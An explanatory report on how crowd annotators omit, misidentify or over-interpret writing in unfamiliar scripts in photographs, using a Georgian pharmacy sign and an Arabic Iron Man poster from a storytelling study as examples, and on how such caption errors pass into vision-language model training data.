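# How annotators misread unfamiliar scripts in photographs, and what this does to vision-language models

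## How photographs are described for AI training

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs learn from photographs paired with text. Some of that text comes from annotators, often paid online workers, who describe or label images for a dataset. Annotators sometimes cannot read the writing in a photograph. For example, a clear photograph of a street in Tbilisi might show a woman in a red coat walking past a shop whose sign reads აფთიაქი, Georgian for "pharmacy", with no green cross to identify it. An annotator who knows English and has never seen Georgian letters must still write a fluent English sentence, which goes into the dataset as a description of the street.

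### Who the annotators are

The best-known collections of described photographs used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers and companies posted small tasks at a fixed price and workers took the ones they qualified for. The site opened in 2005, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), and has now closed permanently, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. The descriptions written there are still in circulation.

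Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave researchers only limited control over who took part, as Rashtchian, Young and colleagues (2010) noted in *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, so researchers added their own filters. To avoid ungrammatical captions, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, admitted only workers from the United States who had passed a short spelling and grammar test. Studies that recruit on Prolific, a newer platform, can use similar filters. *SceneGram* (2025), a study in which people described tangram shapes placed in scenes, used 110 workers, all in the United States with English as their primary language. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text labelling, used people in the US or UK with English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of at least 95 percent.

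These filters are a sensible way to get good English. They also make it less likely that anyone in the pool reads Georgian, Arabic or Tamil. Plenty of people in the United States read those scripts, but requiring English as a first language excludes many of them.

Annotators are paid by the piece. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, collected Dutch descriptions at $0.05 a photograph, in batches of five, with a minimum of 90 seconds per batch. A worker at top speed would spend 18 seconds on each photograph and earn $10 an hour. Actual earnings on Mechanical Turk were usually far lower. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites a median of $2.54 an hour, and estimates that workers did about two and a quarter months of full-time, badly paid work before they qualified for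 better tasks. Since requesters select workers by their record of approved tasks, a worker whose description is rejected can lose future work as well as the five cents. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that workers who find little to say about a picture look for something to add, because too general a sentence might be rejected. They offer this as a plausible explanation after the fact and did not test it.

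People who could read the signs do work on such platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed platform workers in Egypt, where Arabic signs are everywhere, and found that 60 percent held a Bachelor of Science or a technical degree. They worked an average of 12.3 hours a week and earned an average of $58.76 a month. Dividing these averages gives roughly $1.10 an hour. A filter for native English speakers in the US or UK excludes nearly all of them. Finding workers by language can also be slow. The platform that van Miltenburg and colleagues used had no setting for native Dutch speakers, so they restricted the task to experienced workers in the Netherlands, and 72 people took 116 days to describe 2,014 photographs.

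Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a different group of workers in the newer, better-paid part of the trade: laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. More education does not determine which scripts a person can read, and published papers may give little information about this. The checklist behind *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how papers report on their annotators, has entries for age, gender, nationality, country of residence and education. A paper could report all five without showing whether any of its annotators could read a sign in Georgian script.

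### Captions, stories, transcriptions and alt text

Three collections come up again and again in this field:

- Flickr30K consists of 31,783 photographs of people in everyday activities, with 158,915 captions by online workers, by the count of Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*.
- MS COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes with at least five captions each, more than a million captions in all, which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected on Mechanical Turk.
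- VIST, short for Visual Storytelling, consists of sequences of Flickr photographs with short stories written about them, and Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Storytelling*, introduced it.

Flickr30K and COCO were for years the standard datasets for training and testing captioning systems, according to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021). *VIST-GPT* (2025) still builds on VIST.

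A COCO caption is a plain sentence about one picture. Chen and colleagues told their workers to use at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene and skip unimportant details. The rules also barred workers from starting with "There is", guessing at past or future events, imagining what a person might say, or giving people proper names. None of these seven rules covers writing in the image. The annotator looking at the Tbilisi street therefore has to decide alone whether the sign is important, and being unable to read it is an easy reason to leave it out.

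Stories leave more room for invention. Huang and colleagues contrast "sitting next to each other", which anyone can check against the photograph, with "having a good time", which takes some inference. For VIST, workers picked at least five photographs from an album and wrote a sentence or phrase for each, at $0.30 a story. They could skip an album that did not seem to hold a story, such as one of a coin collection. A worker confused by a sign could presumably have skipped the album too, but it would then have looked like an album without a story.

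A transcription records the characters in an image, usually with their positions. Developers use this data for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts writing in an image into machine-readable text. A caption writer can leave out a sign, but a transcriber has to type its characters or mark it as untypable, so the rules for marking such signs matter a great deal.

Alt text is the description attached to an image on a web page, chiefly for people who cannot see the image. In *Concadia*, a study of image texts on Wikipedia, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptions, which stand in for a picture, from captions, which appear beside a picture and add to it. (Most AI research calls both of them captions.) They also point out that people who write alt text generally know the page and why the picture is there, while paid annotators get the photograph without any context.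 This difference matters when an annotator cannot read a sign. The owner of the Tbilisi pharmacy, writing alt text for the shop's website, would almost certainly mention that it is a pharmacy.

Web text is also a flawed source of descriptions, though. Kreiss and colleagues estimate that only 6 percent of images on English Wikipedia had alt text in 2020, and some of it was just the words "alt text". Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 captions from a large collection taken from Flickr and found that 67 gave information nobody could get from the picture, such as the names of people or places. People sharing photographs with friends have little reason to describe what the friends can already see. This was a large part of the case for paying strangers to describe photographs.

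Most of this work has been in English. In *Image captioning in different languages*, van Miltenburg (2024) found captioning datasets in 23 other languages, or 42 counting one large multilingual set, out of some 500 languages in institutional use. Many of those datasets are translations of English captions, including several Arabic versions of COCO and Flickr8K, the forerunner of Flickr30K. If an English-speaking annotator left an Arabic sign out of a caption, a faithful Arabic translation would omit it too, even though its readers could have read the sign.

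### How a model learns from the pairs

A model that writes captions learns by predicting them one word at a time. The training program gives it a photograph and the opening words of its caption, and the model computes how probable each possible next word is. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the caption's actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a very large number of pairs. Huang and colleagues trained their story model this way.

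CLIP, a related kind of model, scores how well a text fits an image. It learns to score the text that came with a photograph higher than texts that came with other photographs. Its training pairs don't have to come from paid annotators. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes one collection whose texts come from the titles and descriptions that Flickr users gave their own photographs, filtered for English.

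Both procedures treat the text as correct. If the annotator mistook the pharmacy for a bakery, "bakery" counts as the right answer for that training pair. Other captions of the same photograph may counteract the error if someone else could read the sign.

### What it takes to read a sign

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, and is distinct from a language. Arabic script is used to write Arabic, Persian, Urdu and other languages, while Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin. An annotator who sees an Urdu shop sign and writes "a sign in Arabic" has recognised the script but misidentified the language. That is a smaller mistake than taking the sign for decoration, but a dataset that records only "right" or "wrong" would not distinguish the two.

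The reason nobody has read the writing also matters. Text is *illegible* when it is too blurred, small or damaged for anyone to make out, like the number plate of a car speeding past the pharmacy. It is *unread* when it is clear in the image but the annotator cannot read it, like the pharmacy sign. A higher-resolution photograph might make the number plate legible, but reading the sign takes an annotator who knows its script.

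In 1939 the art historian Erwin Panofsky distinguished three levels of meaning in pictures, which van Miltenburg and colleagues apply to image descriptions. The first, pre-iconography, is a factual account of what is visible, along with the mood it conveys. The second, iconography, is more specific and draws on knowledge of the picture's culture. The third, iconology, interprets what the picture signifies. Each level requires more knowledge than the one before, and image description datasets typically cover the first two.

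A first-level description of the Tbilisi photograph lists a woman, a street, a shopfront and a board with writing on it. The annotator can write this without reading the sign, as long as they recognise the marks as writing. "A woman walks past a pharmacy in Georgia" is a second-level description, which requires the annotator to read the sign or find another clue to the same facts. A third-level interpretation, such as seeing the picture as a comment on an ageing neighbourhood, would depend on the second-level description, and any mistake in that description would carry over.

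*Describing art* argues that Panofsky's scheme suits art in the Western academic tradition but ignores or misrepresents work from other eras and cultures. This objection is weaker when the levels serve only to sort sentences by the knowledge they require, but it is a useful reminder that "knowledge of the culture" always means knowledge of a particular culture.

The scheme also exposes a difficulty in what Hodosh and colleagues asked for. They wanted descriptions to be generic, calling a place a city street rather than naming it, and to include only what a person can get from the image alone. "Pharmacy" meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on the viewer, because the word is written in the image in large Georgian letters.

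### Forms of misreading

From here on, "misreading" means that an annotator overlooks, misidentifies or wrongly interprets writing or another cultural sign in an image. Misreadings can be sorted into four forms, which contrast with an annotator admitting uncertainty. The grouping and the sample sentences were created for this report.

| Response | Sample sentence for the Tbilisi photograph |
|---|---|
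| Omission | A woman in a red coat walks down a city street. |
| Misidentification | A woman in a red coat passes a shop with scribbles above the door. |
| Marking as foreign or strange | A woman walks past a store with strange foreign writing on it. |
| Confident over-interpretation | A woman hurries home from the bakery with bread for her children. |
| Admitted uncertainty | A woman walks past a shop with a sign in a script I can't read. |

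Misidentification can mean mistaking writing for something else or assigning it to the wrong language ("a sign in Thai"). Calling a sign "foreign" reflects the annotator's perspective, since most people on that street would see it as ordinary local script. Over-interpretation is a type of unwarranted inference in which the annotator adds a detail that the image does not support. A single description, such as "a strange Thai restaurant", can contain several of these errors.

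Evidence of how annotators treat writing they cannot read is uneven. In *Envisioning Narrative Intelligence*, Halperin and Lukin (2023) had people write stories about photographs, one of which showed a poster with Arabic writing. They report that some writers overlooked the Arabic or took it for a scribble, while one admitted to not understanding it. The best-known source for the "foreign" label is a Japanese captioning project, cited by van Miltenburg and colleagues, in which workers applied it to Western photographs in general. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' own examples of unwarranted inference mostly concern people, such as annotators calling a woman with an infant the mother. It is reasonable to expect annotators to treat unread writing in the same ways, but the last two findings do not demonstrate it.

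Omission is the hardest of the four to establish from a finished dataset. A caption that leaves out the pharmacy sign may come from someone who never noticed it, someone who noticed it but could not read it, or a fluent reader of Georgian who followed the COCO rules and judged it an unimportant detail. The caption is the same in all three cases, and researchers cannot tell them apart without a record of what the annotator saw before writing, which ordinary caption datasets do not include.

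## Five stories about a poster with Arabic writing

For the anthology that includes the Arabic poster, Halperin and Lukin had each writer list what they saw in a picture before writing anything else about it. When a story leaves something out, a reader can check whether the writer listed it. Only a few paragraphs of the long paper discuss the poster, and they support weaker conclusions than they first seem to.

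### How the writers worked

Halperin and Lukin collected examples of human storytelling to guide the design of programs that write stories from images. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers with at least 100 approved tasks from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, choosing those countries to get fluent English. Seventy-three people wrote 100 stories about 20 sequences of three pictures, with five different writers for each sequence. Each task paid $2.50 and took 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers read the responses every night and rejected only those that were not in complete, fluent English sentences, so a writer lost no money by ignoring the Arabic or getting it wrong.

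The task had four steps:

1. List the important things visible in the picture, describe them, and state how confident you are.
2. Describe what happens in the picture, in at least two factual sentences.
3. Tell a story across the pictures seen so far, in at least four sentences.
4. Give the story a title.

The pictures appeared one at a time. Writers did the first two steps for every picture, began the story after the second picture and continued it after the third. They could not change earlier answers. Lukin, Hobbs and Voss (2018) had piloted most of these steps, but not the title step, in *A Pipeline for Creative Visual Storytelling*. In VIST, by contrast, one group of people wrote the descriptions and another wrote the stories, so nobody can trace how one person went from describing the pictures to telling a story about them.

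Half of the sequences came from VIST's Flickr photographs, and the other half came from experiments with a small robot. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments. A person elsewhere gave the robot spoken directions inside a house-like building under construction, asked it for photographs, and counted things such as doorways and shoes. The pictures are dim, low-resolution and taken from an odd angle. Halperin and Lukin chose them partly because earlier research had relied on attractive photographs, and partly because stories about search-and-rescue scenes might be useful. One picture shows a poster of the comic-book superhero Iron Man with Arabic writing on it.

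### Reading the anthology

The two researchers analysed the stories by close reading, the slow and detailed reading that literary critics practise. They read the anthology in four rounds, about a quarter at a time. After each round they each wrote a memo on the patterns they had seen, then met to compare. At the end they spent several hours discussing all 100 stories one by one. They considered only what the texts contain, not the writers' personalities or motives. That is reasonable for literary analysis, but it rules out asking why someone left the Arabic out, which is what one most wants to know about the poster.

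Halperin and Lukin grouped their findings under five themes. One is how far writers went beyond the pictures. Some wrote what were in effect long captions, some made reasonable guesses, such as that three people walking outdoors were friends on a Sunday hike, and others invented freely, like the writer who had a troll jump out to discuss an extended car warranty. Another theme is what writers did with objects. Some ignored a plant in one of the robot pictures, while another writer made it a member of a building crew and named it Diane. The researchers also looked at how writers brought in smell, sound and touch, and how they deepened or reversed a picture's mood. The gloomy robot pictures led to stories about both a flesh-eating monster behind a basement door and a happy home renovation.

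The last theme is bias. The robot pictures contain no people, so the writers invented every character in those stories. Several made the construction workers lazy, and one imagined homeless people as likely thieves. The poster is also discussed under this theme, as an example of how writers' familiarity with languages and cultures shapes what they write.

### The poster in four of the stories

Five people wrote about the sequence with the poster. Halperin and Lukin quote from four of their stories:

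| Story | The poster in the writer's list | The poster in the story |
|---|---|---|
| *An Update On The Progress At The Construction Site* | Iron Man in front of Egyptian pyramids, with "something written in Arabic" | One of the building's main investors is an Emirati from Dubai |
| *Iron Man Throws a House Warming Party!* | "an iron man poster" | People wake after a night of drinking and see an Iron Man poster in the back room |
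| *Signs of Life* | "a poster" | Somebody has hung up signs in a language the narrator couldn't understand |
| *Faith in the Unseen* | No quotation in the paper | The narrator tapes a poster to the wall of a new home |

They sort the responses into three approaches: recognising the Arabic, not recognising it, and expressing uncertainty. They use the first three stories in the table as examples. *Faith in the Unseen* appears elsewhere in the paper as an example of a gloomy scene turning cheerful, and the passage they quote has no Arabic in it. They do not quote the fifth story, but the whole anthology is public under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, according to Papers with Code's *Creative Visual Storytelling Anthology* (2023).

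Halperin and Lukin write that some people took the Arabic for a scribble or overlooked it entirely. The example that follows is the party story, whose writer did not mention the Arabic, and no passage they quote mentions a scribble. The quoted text therefore shows that a writer left the Arabic out, but the more striking finding, that some writers mistook it for a scribble, is supported only by the researchers' summary. At most two of the five writers can have made this mistake, since one recognised the Arabic, one wrote about a language, and one left the writing out.

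### Leaving the writing out

The party story is supposed to illustrate a failure to recognise the Arabic. Its writer mentioned no writing in the list or in the quoted part of the story, but, as with the pharmacy sign, the omission alone doesn't show that they never noticed the letters. They may have left the writing out because Iron Man is the obvious detail to use from such a poster in a story about a party.

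The anthology's stories about the plant are a reason for caution here. One writer listed a "tall green plant in the dark corner" but left it out of the story. Another neither listed it nor used it. Halperin and Lukin count both as overlooking the plant, because their definition covers writers who did not detect an object and writers who noticed it but did not narrate it. If they use the word the same way for the poster, "overlooked" means only that the Arabic is missing from the text.

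The list settles the question for the first of the plant writers, but *Signs of Life* shows that it can't for the poster. Its writer listed only "a poster", then built part of the story on not being able to understand the language. A researcher who had only the list would have concluded that this person had missed the writing too. Perhaps the writer noticed it late, since the pictures stayed on the screen during the storytelling step. The instructions also let writers leave out anything they thought unimportant, and lettering is a detail of a poster that is easy to skip. So although a mention in the list shows that the writer saw something, the lack of one is only weak evidence that they missed it.

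Poor image quality is another possible explanation. The letters were clear enough for one writer to recognise Arabic and another to recognise a language, but a blurred line of text on a small or dark screen could still look like a scribble to someone who knows what Arabic looks like. Halperin and Lukin do not report what the poster says or whether a reader of Arabic could make it out in the photograph, so it is unclear how legible the writing was.

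It also leaves open how much the omission matters. If the Arabic only repeats the name Iron Man, the party story lost almost nothing by leaving it out. If the Arabic names a cinema or a city, the story left out the best clue in the picture to where the poster came from.

### From Arabic writing to an investor in Dubai

The person who invented the Dubai investor also wrote the best description of the poster, "something written in Arabic." The phrase correctly identifies the writing as Arabic without making any claim about its meaning, and nothing in the quoted passages suggests that the writer could read it. But the writer then leapt from Arabic on a poster to the nationality of a man who isn't in the picture.

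The leap from Arabic writing to Dubai is also odd, because Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries and the writer had spotted the pyramids, which point to Egypt. Someone reasoning carefully from the poster would have made the investor Egyptian, if they gave him a nationality at all. Dubai may have come to mind because the story is about a building site and the city is famous for property investment. This is a guess, but it would explain why the writer passed over the pyramids.

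In their later work *Artificial Dreams*, Halperin and Lukin (2024) distinguished misrecognitions from leaps in 100 stories that a computer program wrote about images of zebras. The program labels what is in an image, then gives the labels to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which plans and writes the story. In a misrecognition, the program mislabels the image and the story builds on the mistake. For example, it labelled an open landscape as an enclosed area, so the story took place in a zoo's zebra enclosure. In a leap, the story adds something that is not in the image but is plausibly connected to it, as when a narrator who longs to see a zebra thinks of the film *Zootopia*.

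The zebra study's distinction between misrecognition and leaps also applies to writing in images, though the study did not test it. Mistaking Arabic for a scribble is misrecognition, which a sharper photograph or a better-informed writer might prevent. The Dubai investor is a leap from a correct observation, so neither remedy would necessarily have helped. Halperin and Lukin do not treat every leap as a fault. Some of the program's additions amused them, such as the complaint that zebras have no sense of fashion, but about five of the 100 stories showed biases towards gender-based violence or cruelty to animals.

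The Dubai writer was following the third step of the instructions, which told people to be creative and have fun. No reader of the story would take the investor for a fact about the house, but the same sentence in a caption would be an unwarranted inference. Fiction also makes the admission of ignorance in *Signs of Life* harder to interpret. Halperin and Lukin treat it as the writer's own confusion, and they may well be right, but the "I" of the story is a narrator exploring a strange building. A writer who recognised the Arabic could have given that narrator the line for atmosphere.

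The factual descriptions from the second step would be better evidence of how these people might have written captions. The anthology contains 300 of them, three for each story, but the paper quotes none about the poster. Even these descriptions are not pure observation, since the instructions for that step invited writers to draw on their previous experience and expectations.

Halperin and Lukin call all of this "bias", whether a writer recognises the Arabic and writes about an Emirati or leaves the Arabic out. Their reason is the same in each case, that what people know and don't know shows in the stories they write about a picture. But the word is too broad for checking a dataset, because knowing what Arabic looks like is a skill, not recognising it is a gap in knowledge, and assuming that Arabic means Gulf money is a stereotype. A language lesson might fix the gap without changing the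 stereotype.

### What five people can show

The evidence comes from one poster and five people, and the researchers give no counts for their three approaches. The study can therefore show that a response occurs, but it gives almost no idea how often. One of the five people admitted to not understanding the writing. Even if the five were a random sample of English-speaking crowd workers, the standard exact method for small samples makes that result compatible with a true share anywhere from about half a percent to 72 percent.

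The paper also includes no description of the five writers. Halperin and Lukin asked all their writers to complete a demographic survey, but could not enforce this without delaying the collection, so they had no demographic data to report. Any of the five may have been able to read Arabic. Without knowing which of them could, we cannot compare readers with non-readers to see whether unfamiliarity with the script caused the omissions.

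The anthology might also support a comparison between German and Arabic signs. The researchers mention that some of the Flickr pictures contain German and some contain Arabic, but then discuss only the poster. German uses the Latin alphabet, so an English speaker can recognize a German sign as writing without understanding it. If writers regularly mentioned German signs and passed over Arabic ones of similar size and clarity, that would point to the script, rather than the language, as the obstacle. With so few pictures, the result would be suggestive at best.

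Even so, the poster shows that people can treat the same clearly visible sign differently. Workers from one English-speaking pool saw it, and one named the Arabic, one left it out, and one wrote about a language they could not understand. Captioning studies are needed to tell whether people also vary in this way when they write plain captions.

### Many stories and one inscription

Halperin and Lukin think there is no single true story about a set of pictures, so they do not propose to "solve" bias in storytelling. They say people who collect stories should gather several for each set, from varied writers, and keep asking whose point of view each one reflects. Developers could then label harmful stories as bad examples or remove them.

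One of their examples is a landscape photo from Flickr. One writer told a story about it from the viewpoint of Sioux people who discover a crowd of white people marching through the valley. Another wrote about a president sending in jets, and mentioned the Lewis and Clark trail, named after two explorers whom the US government sent west in 1804. The researchers read these stories as the Indigenous and colonial sides of American history, and argue that a collection with only one of them would be misleading.

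Having both stories is clearly better than having one, but a second viewpoint doesn't correct mistakes of fact. The first story has the Sioux driving settlers out of Arizona for decades, though the historical Sioux lived far away on the northern plains. The writer was free to invent this, but someone who used the first story as a source on Indigenous history would be misinformed.

The wording on the poster is also a matter of fact. People can imagine many reasons why an Iron Man poster hangs in an unfinished house, and five stories about it are more interesting than one. But five more stories by people who cannot read Arabic would not reveal what the words are.

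Halperin and Lukin partly allow for this. Besides creativity, they want stories to be "reliable" and "grounded", meaning that objects behave plausibly and the plot fits the pictures. They cite as a failure a computer-written story about a picture of a giraffe in front of a harbour, in which the giraffe never appears and there is no sign of life. But a story can meet these standards, as the party story does, without getting the writing in its pictures right.

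Descriptions that people will rely on as fact need a stricter standard. In search and rescue, the use that helped to justify the robot pictures, someone directing a robot through a damaged building may need to know that there is writing on a wall, and in which language, because it could be a warning. If the description were "something written in Arabic", they would know to find someone who could read it. They would ignore "a scribble", and a story about an investor from Dubai would not help them.

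The four-step task suits this purpose fairly well because it separates a writer's observations from the story. The researchers point out that anyone can check the observations by looking at the picture. That is true of a plant or a shoe, but only someone who reads Arabic can check what the poster says, and the researchers describe no such check.

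## How annotators describe what they do not recognise

Only five people described the Arabic poster, but caption datasets contain thousands of photographs that several people described, sometimes in several countries, and researchers have compared the descriptions. Their examples are mostly objects, food, sports and people, and rarely writing, so the comparisons apply to the pharmacy sign only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because these annotators also had to write a fluent sentence about something they didn't recognise.

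### The same photographs in three languages

Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared their Dutch captions for 1,014 photographs with the English captions in Flickr30K and an existing German set. Each photograph had five captions in each language. They looked through all of them and picked out cases where one group seemed to know something the others did not. These cases show what annotators sometimes do, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

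One photograph shows the back of a street organ, a large mechanical organ on wheels that plays in Dutch shopping streets. All five Dutch annotators called it a street organ, and so did two of the Germans. None of the English-speaking annotators did. One wrote "yellow truck", another "strange looking wood trailer" and a third "unusual looking vehicle".

"Vehicle" is a safe choice because it fits almost anything with wheels. "Unusual" expresses the annotator's surprise, although a reader would probably take it as a fact about the vehicle. "Truck" is a more specific guess and probably wrong. The person who wrote it added that the truck stood in front of the Swarovski store. They had presumably read the name over the shop, which gave them something definite to say about a confusing scene. An annotator looking at the Tbilisi street could not do this, because there the shop sign is the confusing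 part.

People sometimes use a vague word for something they recognise. Those who know that a dog is an affenpinscher usually still call it a dog, because other people expect that level of detail. Ignorance better explains the vague descriptions of the street organ, since every Dutch annotator used the specific word and two of the English speakers wrote that the organ looked odd.

The second case is a photograph of a man sitting by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris, with the Luxor Obelisk and the Arc de Triomphe behind him. Of the three Dutch annotators who recognised something about the place, one named the garden, one wrote that it was a square in Paris, and one mentioned the Arc de Triomphe. No German or American named the place correctly, and one American mistook the obelisk for the Washington Monument, presumably because both are obelisks. The others described the man's white hoodie,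 his chair and the fountain.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues see this as a common way of handling unfamiliarity, in which annotators write about something they do know instead. They argue that it undermines the popular assumption that whatever annotators mention in a caption must be what matters in the picture. If people write about the hoodie because they can't name the garden, its mention in the caption doesn't show that the hoodie matters.

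It is hard to be sure this is what happened, for the same reason as with a caption that leaves out a shop sign. The man is a reasonable subject for one simple sentence, and van Miltenburg and colleagues note that people who are familiar with something can describe it specifically but don't always do so. Two of the five Dutch annotators didn't identify the place either.

Vocabulary can also limit what annotators write. In another photograph, a man wears the hat and jersey of the Denver Broncos, an American football team. Two of the five American annotators named the team, and three wrote that he was tailgating, which means having an informal meal in the car park outside a stadium. No Dutch or German annotator named the team, and neither language has a word for tailgating, so even someone who knew the custom would have had to describe it piece by piece. Similarly, an annotator who remembers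 the letters on the pharmacy from a holiday in Georgia, but has no name for the script, would have to describe it instead.

The clearest errors concern sports. For each of the set's seven pictures of American football, at least one Dutch annotator called the game rugby, and at least one German did so for six of them. For each of the three rugby pictures, at least one American called the game soccer or football, though everyone recognised soccer when it was pictured.

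"At least one" could mean anything from one wrong caption in five to all five, so the Dutch annotators got the sport wrong in at least 7 of their 35 captions of American football, or 20 percent. These errors are more troublesome for a dataset than the captions of the unusual vehicle, because the annotators didn't know they were guessing. They thought they recognised the sport, so they had no reason to hedge, and a reader has no reason to doubt the captions.

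### Guesses about people and their purposes

Annotators also make unwarranted inferences, even about ordinary scenes. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) uses as its main example a photograph of a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and looking at each other. One annotator described only this. Three others wrote about a boss or manager talking to an employee, in two cases to criticise her. The fifth wrote that the two people worked for Sonic, an American fast-food chain.

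Van Miltenburg went through part of Flickr30K and sorted such inferences into six kinds. The right-hand column of the table has an invented example of each, written as part of a caption for the Tbilisi street.

| Kind of inference | Example from Flickr30K | Imagined equivalent in Tbilisi |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A manager is scolding a worker | The woman is running errands |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people are African-American, whatever the country | The woman is Russian |
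| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | It is market day |
| Goal | A climber fastens his harness to have some fun | She wants to buy bread |
| Relation | Older people near children are their parents | The man behind her is her husband |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer | She works in the bakery |

In the ethnicity row, annotators called people who looked Asian to them "Chinese" or "Japanese", much as someone might call any unfamiliar rounded script "Thai". In both cases, the annotator chose a specific label where a broader one would have been safe.

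A guess can be wrong even when several annotators make it. The three who wrote about a manager presumably worked separately and shared a stereotype about who gives orders to whom. Van Miltenburg thinks this consistency is the main danger, because a model trained on such captions could learn the stereotype as a fact about pictures. The habit isn't limited to Americans. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found a photograph of an older woman whom Dutch, German and English-speaking annotators all described as a grandmother.

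People guess freely about offices and families, so an invented detail in a caption of the Tbilisi street would not show that the unread sign caused it. The same annotator might have written that the woman was going home to her children if she had been leaving a shop in Ohio with a sign in English. To attribute such details to the unread sign, a researcher would have to show that people invent more when they can't read it.

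Social psychologists have found that people offer more explanations for behaviour that goes against a stereotype than for behaviour that fits it. Van Miltenburg suggests that annotators might likewise offer more explanations for odd pictures. In one example, an annotator made up a school event about other cultures to explain a photograph of a dancing woman. Unfamiliar writing might also prompt explanations, but van Miltenburg did not test the idea on Flickr30K or on signs.

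Whether an inference is unwarranted also depends on what the annotator knows, as with the word "pharmacy" in a caption of the Tbilisi street. Van Miltenburg counts "Sonic employees" as going beyond the picture, but the annotator may have recognised the uniform from eating at Sonic. In that case the caption is no more of a guess than the Dutch caption that named the Tuileries.

### What people think is worth mentioning

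Annotators who recognise everything in a picture still have to choose what to mention, and their choice depends on what they regard as normal. Linguists call a feature *marked* when speakers mention it because it departs from the default, and *unmarked* when they take it for granted. English speakers say "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse" because many of them expect a nurse to be a woman.

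Van Miltenburg looked for this pattern in the 697 Flickr30K photographs with the word "baby" in a caption, and counted 504 of white babies, 66 of Asian babies and 36 of black babies. A search for phrases such as "Asian baby" found labels for race or ethnicity in three of the photographs of Asian babies (about 5 percent), four of those of black babies (about 11 percent) and five of those of white babies (about 1 percent). The differences fit the idea that annotators treated white as the default, but they are based on only twelve labelled photographs. Most of the photographs of Asian and black babies had no such label either, at least among the phrases van Miltenburg searched for.

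The Dutch and German captions follow the same pattern. Annotators in both languages called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the same photograph. White people are the majority in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, so van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that annotators in all three countries saw no need to mention that someone was white. They also offer a less troubling reason for some of the labels, which is that people in traditional dress, such as Scotsmen in kilts, deliberately show that they belong to a group.

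If markedness is the explanation, annotators with a different default should mention different things, and this has been observed twice in Asia. Li, Lan and colleagues collected Chinese captions for photographs that already had English ones in *Adding Chinese Captions to Images* (2016). One photograph shows a woman taking a picture. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, the English-speaking annotators called her Asian, while the Chinese annotators called her middle-aged. Both descriptions may well have been right. Li, Lan and colleagues suspected that Asian faces were too common for their annotators to remark on.

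The other observation comes from the Japanese project that Takashi Miyazaki and Nobuyuki Shimizu ran in 2016 with pictures from COCO. Workers in the pilot study often called Western photographs "foreign" or "overseas", until the researchers changed the instructions to prevent this. Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who report this, give no counts. They also don't mention whether English shop signs and number plates contributed, though these would be an obvious clue that a street was not in Japan.

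People also reveal their expectations when they describe what is missing. An annotator who writes that a boy is eating pie "without utensils" evidently expects people to eat pie with a fork. Similarly, "a shop with a sign that isn't in English" would suggest that the annotator expected English. Such negations are rare. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found 27 in the English captions, 20 in the German and 11 in the Dutch, out of 5,070 in each language. They conclude that the three groups use negation at about the same rate, but the English count is more than twice the Dutch one.

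Markedness and the Tuileries strategy lead to opposite predictions about unread writing. If people mention whatever departs from their default, an American should be more likely to mention a Georgian sign than an English one, and to call it foreign. But if people avoid what they can't identify, the American should be less likely to mention it. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. The writers who saw the Arabic poster included one who mentioned the Arabic and one who left it out, so that case doesn't show which prediction is right.

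### Outsiders and insiders

Another way to find out what annotators miss is to show their captions to people who know the subject better. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) did this in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, using VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people who wanted to know what was in them. Each photograph has five captions by paid annotators. The researchers hired 165 people from many countries through Prolific and asked them to search the dataset for a photograph connected with their culture, such as one of a food brand, a book or a banknote. They kept the 324 photographs, from 60 cultures, that at least two people had chosen.

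More than 96 percent of these annotators proposed a new caption with cultural information in it, but the task encouraged them to do so. The form included the question "Do you have a better suggestion for the image caption?" and an instruction to reflect the culture in the answer. The annotators had also just picked the photograph for its cultural content. Most people would then find something to add even to a good caption, so the figure is not a failure rate for the original captions. The new captions were also very similar in wording to the originals, so many of the revisions may have been small.

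Two people had to agree that a photograph belonged to a culture but, judging by the description of the method, nobody had to confirm that the new caption proposed for it was accurate.

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 60 people, again through Prolific, to find out whether such details matter to people who rely on captions. They used the platform's filters to find people without normal or corrected-to-normal vision, a group that can include people with fairly mild impairments as well as blind people. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated cultural information in captions at 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They also tended to prefer short captions. A caption can include cultural information and stay short if it replaces a vague term with a more specific one, such as "banknote" with "Jordanian banknote".

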